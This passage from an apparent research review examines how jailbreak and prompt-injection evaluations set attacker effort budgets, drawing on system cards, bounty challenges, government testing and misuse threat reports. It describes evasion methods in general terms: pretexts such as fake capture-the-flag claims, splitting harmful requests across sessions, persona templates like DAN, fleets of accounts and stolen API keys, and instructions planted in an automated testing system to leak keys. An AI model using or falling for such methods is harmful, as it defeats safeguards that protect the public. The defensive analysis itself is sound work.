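Gemini 3.7 Flash is at least 26 points ahead of each of the four weakest models at 150 calls, but only five points ahead at 320, where those four are indistinguishable. Gemini 4 Argon fails the doubling check, since slightly more than doubling the calls raised the attack's success rate from 13% to 34%. More calls would probably raise it further, and enough of them might eliminate the last difference in the table too.

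Researchers can also account for an attack's downsides for the attacker when they measure its success. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) does this for attacks that remove refusals by editing a model's weights. Its attacker weighs the success rate against the resources the attack uses and any damage to the model's general ability, and stops when another round of editing isn't worth it. A worst-case success rate wouldn't reflect either the resources or the damage.

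### From effort to risk

Knowing how much effort an attack takes is useful only if one also knows how much effort attackers are willing to make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could combine the two, using the example of novices with less than $30,000 who want to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

A red team, which is a group hired to attack the system, first measures how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. The developer adds time for obstacles tested separately, such as account bans, and uses the result to estimate S(t), the chance that someone who spends time t on the whole project succeeds. Experts estimate w(t), the share of people who would spend that long before giving up. With N people making an attempt, the expected number of successes is

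$$N\sum_t w(t)\,S(t).$$

Suppose 100 people try, of whom 90 give up after a month and 10 continue for a year. Without safeguards, 2% of the first group and 30% of the second succeed, which gives 1.8 + 3 = 4.8 expected successes. Now suppose that safeguards that take about three weeks to evade lower these rates to 0.2% and 28%. The expected number falls to 0.18 + 2.8, or about 3. The safeguards stop nine-tenths of the successes among people who give up early but hardly affect the persistent group, which now accounts for nearly all the risk.

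A test with an unlimited attacker would show only that the safeguards can be evaded. Clymer and colleagues' method estimates how much the safeguards help, but the estimate depends on experts' guesses about how persistent attackers are.

### Does deterrence need cryptographic hardness?

Nasr and colleagues anticipated the argument that a defence is good enough if breaking it would take too much computation. They accepted that many real systems are secure only for this reason, but they distinguished computation beyond the reach of current technology from a few days of GPU time. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours is not secure in the cryptographic sense.

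A defence doesn't need cryptographic hardness to deter an attacker. At $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 100 chips costs $4,800 for a day. That would deter a spammer who expects to earn $50 from the attack, but not a novice with $30,000 and a serious purpose, or a government. The price per use also falls if the attacker can reuse or sell the result, as with a universal suffix.

Deterrence also works best when attackers need repeated access. *Security Without Detection* (2025) proposes protecting small internet-connected devices by making each attempt expensive for the attacker. It estimates that attackers would pay hundreds or thousands of times as much as defenders, but it excludes attacks that need to succeed only once and state attackers for whom an extra attempt costs almost nothing. A jailbreak that yields one dangerous answer may need to succeed only once, so the cost argument is much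 stronger for spam and petty fraud than for catastrophic misuse.

### What can each test establish?

A single successful attack refutes the claim that a defence is robust, however large the attacker's budget. If every attack tried fails, the defence may still be weak, because nobody can try all possible attacks. Nasr and colleagues therefore described a good evaluation as one in which the evaluators try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail.

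A test that limits the attacker's budget can estimate what a successful attack costs, but only from the attacks that researchers have tried. A claim that a successful attack costs at least $10,000 covers every possible attack, as does a claim that none exists. Researchers estimating costs therefore also need to test with attackers who know the defence's design and adapt to it. The two sides disagree about how much the attacker may spend, but a test in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence is poor evidence for either.

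Results from 2026 show that such estimates can quickly go out of date. When Kurakin and colleagues used three older Gemini models as attackers, none succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 calls in the main comparison. With Argon as the attacker, 13% of attacks succeeded within the same number of calls. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that a newer attack succeeded 36.6% of the time on one set of banking tasks, compared with 13.9% for the evolutionary search used by Nasr and colleagues, with the same query budget.

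Developers can partly compensate for a limited test by making the attack easier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests giving red teams full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the safeguards during the test, because real attackers might put in much more effort than the red team. This adds a margin of safety, though nobody knows how many extra hours of attack a loosened safeguard makes up for.

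### Defences tested against adaptive attackers since 2025

Some developers of defences have adopted stronger tests, in which the attacker still has a budget but takes the defence into account. PIPETTE assumes that the attacker knows the agent's architecture and the defence, and is tested against two automated searches that learn from earlier attempts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker by reinforcement learning for each defended model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses six adaptive attacks and finds that they succeed more often than fixed ones against every type of defence it compares.

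The most promising results come from defences that don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) set an adaptive attacker against nine configurations designed to protect secrets. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it. If the attempts were independent, that would put this attacker's success rate below about 0.02% per attempt, but a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

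Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, which fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. They explained that these defences would guarantee that attacks on most of their scenarios fail, but suit only a limited set of tasks. Their finding that all 12 defences failed therefore doesn't extend to this group.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of rules. Prompt injections succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack on the language model that writes Progent's rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

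The low figure may partly reflect a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten template against a small model. They suspected that disguising the request to fool the rule-writer had also made the agent less likely to follow it. They did not try a gradient-based attack or one that uses only actions the rules already allow.

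## How do AI developers and government testers set the effort of their attacks?

AI developers and government testers measure the effort of their attacks in attempts per scenario, expert hours, prize money, or the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests). They usually explain what their tests measure, but seldom why they stopped testing where they did.

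### Attempts in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe the model's risks and how it was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives prompt injection results for 1 to 200 attempts. An attempt is one run of an agent through a task that contains the attacker's text, so it can include many calls to the target model.

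Gray Swan, a security company that worked with British and American government institutes, built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks in its public competitions. It chose attacks that had worked on many models and tried them in 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

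Those attackers used ready-made text and learned nothing from the model's responses. Kurakin and colleagues used adaptive agents, which succeeded against the same model in 69% of scenarios within 150 calls. The scenarios were different, but the gap is a reason not to treat 9.2% as a general measure of the model's safety.

Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Some tests included probes, which inspect material for hidden instructions before the agent acts on it. The browser tests used attacks that red teamers had developed against an older Claude model. In those tests, "auto mode" means the probes plus a check on the agent's actions.

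| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, original Shade, with probes | 200 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade, with probes | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, with or without probes | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
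| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser, with auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The share of attempts that succeeded estimates an attacker's chance of success with a single try, while the share of scenarios counts those where at least one try succeeded. In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. They were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in two of the 14 scenarios, or 14%, which is 200 times the rate per attempt.

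The gap between the success rates for one attempt and for many is smaller when successes cluster in certain scenarios. In the original coding test with probes, if every attempt had had a 2.05% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 98% of scenarios within 200 tries. It actually broke 45%, so some scenarios must have been much easier than others.

The number of attempts can matter a lot to a customer. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

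### Why 200 attempts?

Anthropic described the threat model in its Shade tests as "deliberately permissive". Real attackers usually can't practise on their exact target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points suggest that allowing 200 attempts is generous, but they are equally good reasons for choosing 100 or 1,000.

The argument about detection is also weaker when an attacker has many targets. Anthropic itself pointed out that someone could send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If the agent reading each inbox had a 2% chance of obeying the email, about 20 agents would obey it, even though each received only one attempt.

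The coding results also depend on which model answered. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that sends requests it flags as cybersecurity risks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the original Shade test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The overall attack success rate therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8, though it is the right figure for a customer who will use the whole product.

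For jailbreaks, Anthropic gives an automated attacker 400 calls to the protected model on each cybersecurity task. The attacker can see when a safeguard blocks a request and go back to an earlier point to try something else. It succeeds only if a program confirms that it achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files in a sealed test environment. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5. As with the 200 attempts, Anthropic did not explain why it chose 400.

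OpenAI gives less detail about attempts. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on offline tests, regression tests (which check that known attacks still fail) and red-teaming by employees, outsiders and automated systems. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI said that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a request that works.

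Results against a fixed attack, such as a single known jailbreak, also don't show how hard it would be to find a different one. The US government imposed export controls after someone reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic brought the model back in July 2026 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases.

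### Bounties for breaking constitutional classifiers

Public challenges let a developer recruit many attackers at once. Anthropic has used them to test its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained from a written list of what a model may and may not discuss. Sharma and colleagues (2025) described the first challenge in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It ran through HackerOne, a company that manages reward programmes for finding security flaws, and participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers switched on.

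Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but none of the 183 active participants found one. They had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not be dangerous in themselves. A language model graded each answer by how much of the expected harmful information it contained.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the challenge, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Nobody timed the participants, so the estimate relies partly on a survey of them.

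That total averages about 26 hours per person. It is weak evidence about what one person could do in 4,720 hours, more than two years of full-time work, because someone who kept going would learn from earlier failures. Even if every participant had the same constant chance of success per hour, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours would be statistically compatible with a rate of about one every 1,600 hours.

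In February 2025, Anthropic opened a second challenge to the public, with eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got past all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The two results show that a long run of attacks without a success guarantees little, but they don't show that the classifiers had become weaker, because the two challenges used different questions.

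*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a newer version of the system that uses less compute for more than 1,700 hours, and reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks. Participants again tried to get answers to eight questions. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards.

Any such threshold affects how much effort an attack appears to take. A jailbreak that obtained 45% of the information on each of the eight questions would count as eight failures, yet a real attacker might combine the partial answers with material from elsewhere. A lower threshold would count those answers as successes, but it would also count vague ones.

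Some people might have joined for free access to the model, so the paper counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked by the classifier. This is a sensible way to exclude people doing ordinary work, but it could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifier.

Disputes about what counts as a successful attack continue after a model's release. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said that some of the outputs came from other models and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A judge that counts every answer except a refusal as a success would have counted the outputs that did come from Fable 5. Anthropic's stricter standard is closer to what matters for safety, but the company was judging its own product.

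### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures effort by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, looks for attacks that get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Experts needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, about 40 times as long.

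Some of that difference comes from reuse. For the first system, the experts found and applied a publicly known vulnerability, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. For the second, they had to develop a new attack. The defender benefits when no ready-made attack is available, but the factor of 40 doesn't mean that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder. That factor also comes from only two tests by one team.

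The gains were uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the improvement to developers' investment in particular areas. The Institute's data fit this explanation, since a model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its robustness.

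Figures from 2026 are mostly about cybersecurity, and experts still need only hours to find a jailbreak. The Decoder reported that the Institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version.

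The Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to its July launch, according to the security firm Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. Some took only hours to find, but the testers had extensive grey-box access, meaning they knew or could see things about the safeguards that ordinary users can't.

The research organisation FAR.AI used a different measure and got a more reassuring result for a model in the same family. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 for less than an estimated $14,000. The estimated costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of 100.

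The two findings on GPT-5.6 can both be right, because inside information can save an attacker a lot of work, the Institute's results concern only cyber requests, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the weaknesses before launch. A reader who saw only one of the findings could easily misjudge how hard the model is to break.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Universal jailbreak found? |
|---|---|---|---|
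| UK AI Security Institute | Earlier leading system, biology | 10 minutes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Later leading system, biology | Over 7 hours | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by The Decoder | GPT-5.5, cyber | 6 hours | Yes |
| HackerOne participants, reported by Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers | About 4,720 hours in total | No |
| Trajectory Labs, reported by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, cyber | About 74 hours | No |

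In this table, the Institute's figures are the time until an attack worked, while the other two are the total time people spent without finding a working attack. The HackerOne total is therefore not evidence that its target was hundreds of times harder to break than the Institute's.

### What hours capture and what they miss

A count of queries leaves out much of what a human attacker does, such as planning, reading about a safeguard, practising on another model or adapting an old attack. Measuring effort in hours includes this work if the testers record it. The hours also depend on skill, since an expert may need far less time than a beginner even if both send the same number of queries.

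Staff at Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours, or roughly 88 an hour. Another contractor, 10a Labs, used more than 6,700 prompts, some of them automated. The counts are almost the same, but automated prompts can take very little human time, so the two tests may have involved quite different amounts of thought.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic concluded that one was permitted defensive work and that the testers had obtained the other ten through separate requests that its policy allows. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but a second, weaker AI model supplied critical steps each time, so Anthropic reported that nobody had produced a working exploit with Fable 5.1 alone. A real attacker can also use more than one model, so how much Fable 5.1 contributed matters at least as much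 as whether it did everything itself. Anthropic expected that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1, which would make its contribution small.

Hours from different testers are hard to add together or compare. A specialist who has broken many systems does more in an hour than a newcomer, and a hint about how a filter works might save days. Automated attackers can also search all night without adding any human hours.

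Prizes also affect who takes part and how long they keep trying. Someone who thinks they have a 1% chance of winning $15,000 can expect to earn $150, which buys very little of an experienced security consultant's time. People who enjoy the challenge may keep trying for much longer. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak, or who could sell it for more than the prize, has a reason not to enter. The same applies to the contest run by Nasr and colleagues.

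### From testing hours to a particular attacker

To turn these measurements into an estimate of risk, a developer has to specify who the attacker is. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues considers novices and estimates their delay from the time a red team took.

The UK AI Security Institute's figures could go into such a calculation, but they would first have to be converted from expert hours to novice hours. The Institute says that a novice would take "far longer" but doesn't give a number. If a novice needed 20 times as long, for example, seven expert hours would become 140 novice hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. That would discourage many people but not someone prepared to spend a year. Testing some novices directly would be one way to measure the difference.

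Company frameworks instead define an attacker by describing whom a model could help. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged that the model underlying Fable 5.1 had reached this threshold, and released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Those safeguards need to stop a person with that background, but the 74 hours that professionals spent on cybersecurity tasks are a poor basis for estimating how long such a person would keep trying or how far they would get.

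OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss came closer to connecting the two because they specified the attacker's skills and budget. But that attacker could retrain the model, so the result doesn't apply to someone who can only send prompts to a hosted service.

In a draft scale published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic tries to connect effort with harm for individual cyber jailbreaks. The scale scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Together, the scores give a severity level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

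A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for how easily an attacker could obtain it. One that takes months of specialist work gets zero, and so does one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential. These last two carry different risks, because if the researcher found the jailbreak in an afternoon, someone else could soon find it too, despite the secrecy. Recording how many hours each discovery took would distinguish the two and give safety cases some of the data they need.

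## Do research budgets match what real attackers can spend?

Most attack budgets in the literature don't match any particular attacker's resources. They usually cap the number of attempts at a single request on a single model, while real attackers spread their work across many accounts and switch models when one refuses. A limit of 20 queries might suit a casual user, but companies have sent millions of queries. Other budgets limit something that no attacker needs to keep small, such as the distance from the original embedding.

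Evidence on real attackers comes mainly from threat reports, in which AI developers and security agencies describe misuse they have found. Most attackers in these reports want a model's help with a larger task, such as breaking into a company's network, and getting past a refusal is only one step.

### What attackers do when a model refuses

Many attackers simply change their story. Google described one who asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a compromised system. When Gemini refused, the attacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking exercise. Gemini then helped, and the attacker used the same pretext for several weeks. In a similar example from Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a hacking group told Gemini to act as a security expert to get its help finding flaws in routers. Neither approach takes any computation beyond the queries.

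Other attackers make each request look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. In another case, a company used Claude to play thousands of fake people on dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions read like ordinary role-play. An attack success rate measured on openly harmful requests is weak evidence of how often attacks like these succeed.

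None of these methods needs gradients, and tests by Luo and Han suggest why an attacker might not bother with gradient search against a closed model. They tried GCG suffixes found on other models, along with several kinds of ready-made template:

| Attack | Calls allowed per request | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 15 | 7% | 5% |
| GCG suffixes from other models | 15 | 15% | 2% |
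| DAN, a template that gives the model a persona | 5 | 0% | 1% |
| SeqBreak, a template that disguises the request | 36 | 98% | 60% |

SeqBreak had more calls than the others, but that explains little of its lead, because the plain request succeeded only 8% and 6% of the time with 36 calls. DAN did worse than the plain request, though it still worked on 95% of requests to Vicuna, an older model. Luo and Han suggested that developers had since trained their models to resist fixed personas. A casual user who copies a famous jailbreak may therefore gain nothing, while someone who finds a newer template may need very few attempts.

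### Why attack a guarded model at all?

An attacker can also avoid safeguards by using a model that has none. In its November 2026 blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found attackers pairing automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks let AI agents carry out break-ins, but their developers originally meant them for authorised security tests.

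Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no query limit and no account to lose. They may not have to remove the safeguards themselves, since Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that underground markets sell jailbroken models.

The open model also has to be good enough for the job. Lawfare cited an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. The evaluation found that the model was competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Attackers can probably use an open model for routine steps, but they still have to get past a provider's safeguards if they need the best available model.

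Attackers switch between hosted models too. Anthropic found a platform that resold Claude access to virologists in countries where Claude isn't available. After Claude's safeguards blocked some requests, the platform's developers began sending biology questions to more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if Claude received a request it would normally refuse. Anthropic also reported that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities and turned to two models whose safeguards its staff considered weaker.

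These attackers gave up on a guarded model instead of sending it thousands more queries. That can be a success for the defence if the attackers' alternative is worse. Classifiers blocked a researcher working on bird flu viruses from using Anthropic's stronger models for the work, leaving only the weakest ones, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help. A query budget for a guarded model therefore matters most when the attacker needs something that less guarded models can't provide.

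### How many queries have attackers sent?

The closest real counterpart to a budget of 10,000 queries is a trial that Anthropic attributed to an unnamed AI lab. The lab wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides partly to stop competitors from training on it. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. This is much like a Best-of-N attack, except that the lab was looking for a reusable method rather than the answer to one question.

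ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported more than 100,000 prompts designed to expose and copy Gemini's reasoning, and said Google's systems countered them automatically.

The largest totals come from campaigns to train one model on another's answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic attributed the four campaigns below to Chinese AI companies. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that every account did the same amount of work.

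| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

At Alibaba's peak rate, 10,000 queries would take about five minutes. At that campaign's average rate for one account, they would take 12 days. The Moonshot figures show that an attacker with thousands of accounts may need to send only a few queries from each, which makes per-account limits much less useful.

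These totals don't show that anyone would send 10,000 queries to get one harmful answer. The companies wanted training data on a wide range of tasks, and most of their requests were probably individually harmless. Google saw a state-linked group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways to exploit them, rather than to try repeatedly to get past a refusal.

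### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports rarely give the number of attempts an attacker made before succeeding or giving up, which is the most important number for setting an attack budget. For example, Anthropic reported that it had blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, but not how many, or how often the group rephrased them.

Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic said its cases were the most notable and novel ones and not typical misuse, so they may overstate the skill of the average attacker. Published cases could also understate the skill of the best attackers, because developers can't report attackers they never catch. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid being watched.

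A provider cannot see a GCG search that an attacker runs on private hardware, though it could notice the odd-looking suffixes once the attacker sends them. The absence of GCG searches from the cases above is therefore only weak evidence that nobody runs them.

The attacks that companies report also change quickly. Google (2026) said in February that it had not seen advanced state-linked groups attack frontier models directly, although companies frequently tried to copy the models. By September, Anthropic had described a criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all without success.

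### What limits an attacker on a hosted service?

The price of queries is seldom a serious obstacle for attackers. At $10 per million output tokens and 250 tokens per response, 20 responses cost 5 cents and 10,000 cost $25. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer could cost ten or more times as much, which a serious attacker could still afford.

Enforcement can seriously hinder an attacker, and it led He and colleagues to treat calls to the target model as the scarce resource. A rate limit mostly slows the attacker down, but abuse detection makes some calls far riskier than others, because a flagged call brings the account closer to suspension.

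A simple model shows the size of this effect. Suppose each call costs c, the provider flags a share f of calls, it suspends an account after k flags, and a replacement account costs A. On average, N calls then cost

$$N\left(c+\frac{fA}{k}\right).$$

The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume 10,000 calls at a quarter of a cent each and suspension after ten flags.

| Share of calls flagged | Price of a new account | Accounts used up | Cost of calls | Cost of accounts |
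|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | 10 | $25 | $200 |
| 50% | $20 | 500 | $25 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $1 | 500 | $25 | $500 |

With $20 accounts, a flagged call costs about $2, or 800 times as much as an unflagged one. Best-of-N would probably be expensive, because it sends thousands of thinly disguised copies of a harmful request. An attack that needs only a few carefully disguised prompts could be much cheaper, even if each prompt takes more work to write. Studies that count every target call equally don't capture this difference, but they could also report how many calls a standard filter would flag.

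A flagged request can also expose an attacker's other activity, so the attacker can lose much more than one account. Anthropic's investigation of the virology platform began after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic eventually banned every account it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the network that disguised the users' locations.

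But the platform's operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. Other attackers have also found ways to make suspension cheap:

- **Many accounts.** OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that it linked to a single Russian-speaking operator, who used them through proxies to develop malware. Google described automated systems that register accounts, exploit free trials and move on to new ones. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another.
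- **Stolen access.** An API key is a code that lets a program use an account and charges the account's owner. A French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The activist paid nothing for the queries, and any suspension would have fallen on somebody else.
- **Resold access.** Resellers offer access through accounts they control, so the buyer doesn't need to open one. This carries its own risks. One group that advertised cheap access to Claude secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

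Providers have responded by looking for networks of accounts instead of banning accounts one at a time. Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. In the cost model, identity checks raise A, the price of a replacement account. The checks help less against stolen keys, since the account already belongs to a real customer.

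### Three attackers and five budgets

The profiles below are illustrations, not estimates of how many such people exist or what they typically spend.

A **casual user** has one chat account, a free evening and no programming skills. A **motivated individual** has $2,000 and five accounts, and can write programs and rent a GPU. A **well-funded group** has $1 million, several engineers, its own hardware and access to thousands of accounts.

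In the table, a budget is too tight if the attacker could easily spend more than the study allows, and too generous if the attacker could not spend that much. It is unrelated if it limits something the attacker would not use or would have no reason to limit.

| Budget in the study | Casual user | Motivated individual | Well-funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG search of 500 steps | Unrelated | Too tight | Too tight |
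| 20 queries | About right | Too tight | Too tight |
| 10,000 queries | Too generous | Depends on detection | Too tight |
| Small change to embeddings | Unrelated | Unrelated | Unrelated |
| 1,000 fine-tuning steps | Unrelated | Too tight | Too tight |

The casual user can't run a suffix search such as GCG, but could paste in a suffix that someone else had found. The motivated individual could afford nearly 900 full searches at about $2.29 each, the figure estimated earlier for a model with 8 billion parameters. Versions of GCG that stop after 5 or 10 steps therefore use far less than anyone able to run the attack could spend. The motivated individual probably wouldn't choose GCG, though, because a good template is likely to work better against a closed model, and fine-tuning is a simpler way to remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Studies that run GCG directly on a model also assume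 access to its gradients, which overstates what any outsider attacking a closed model can do.

Someone typing by hand could plausibly send 20 queries in an evening, but a program can send far more. A low limit can still reveal a weakness. An attack that He and colleagues designed succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls to the target model.

The motivated individual can easily pay for **ten thousand queries** but may run out of accounts. If the provider suspends an account after ten flagged queries, five accounts allow 50. That means about 100 queries if half are flagged and about 5,000 if 1% are. Someone willing to buy stolen or resold access could make many more. For the well-funded group, 10,000 queries are a small experiment, as the lab's trial of 12,000 techniques showed.

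**Changes to embeddings.** The radius is unrelated for all three, since anyone able to alter a model's vectors can ignore it.

Fine-tuning a small open-weight model for a thousand steps costs about a dollar, so both the individual and the group would keep going if the safeguards still held. The casual user would more likely download a model that someone else had already altered.

All these judgements could change with the attacker's goal. For prompt injection, a budget of even 20 attempts per victim may be too generous, but the attacker can target many victims, as with the email sent to a thousand inboxes. Anthropic described a criminal group that planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, causing the system to reveal its API keys. From the same infrastructure, the group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, making small changes to a method that had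 already worked. A budget for this attacker would need to limit both the number of targets and the attempts on each.

Someone seeking help with a biological weapon may not accept a poor answer from an unguarded model, though a fraudster might. Studies that use one set of harmful requests for every attacker don't distinguish between these cases. Sorting requests by whether an open model can already answer them would show where jailbreaking the guarded model gives an attacker help that an open model can't.

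### Are unrealistic attacks still worth testing?

Researchers can reply that a test doesn't need to imitate a real attacker to be useful. An unlikely attack can reveal a weakness that someone later exploits with an easier attack, and an attack that only experts can run today may soon be cheap and widely available.

Recent history supports the second point. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals, using the same method. Free programs such as PentAGI now provide much of the software that the first group needed. A researcher who dismissed the method in 2025 as available only to governments would have been wrong within a year.

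The reply is strongest when the research budget exceeds what real attackers have. A model that withstands an attacker with gradient access and 10,000 queries should also withstand someone who uses the same methods with fewer resources. If the model fails, developers learn about a weakness before it becomes easy to exploit, though the result may exaggerate the danger to ordinary users.

Saving computation is a reasonable aim in an experiment, but it is a poor reason to set an attack budget too low. A model that withstands 10 steps of GCG or 20 queries may fail against an attacker who spends a few dollars more.

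When a budget is unrelated to any choice an attacker makes, researchers need evidence that their results apply to real attacks. Training against small embedding changes protected models from many GCG suffixes but was much less effective against PAIR's rewritten requests. The attackers in the threat reports rely mostly on plausible stories and harmless-looking requests, so stopping odd-looking suffixes is weak evidence that a defence would stop these attackers.

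## When can attack success rates from different papers be compared?

Two papers can report very different attack success rates for the same model without contradicting each other. One may count a goal as met if any of several hundred responses is harmful, while the other checks a single response per goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger, or which model is safer, are based on comparing rates measured in different ways like these.

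### What a success rate estimates

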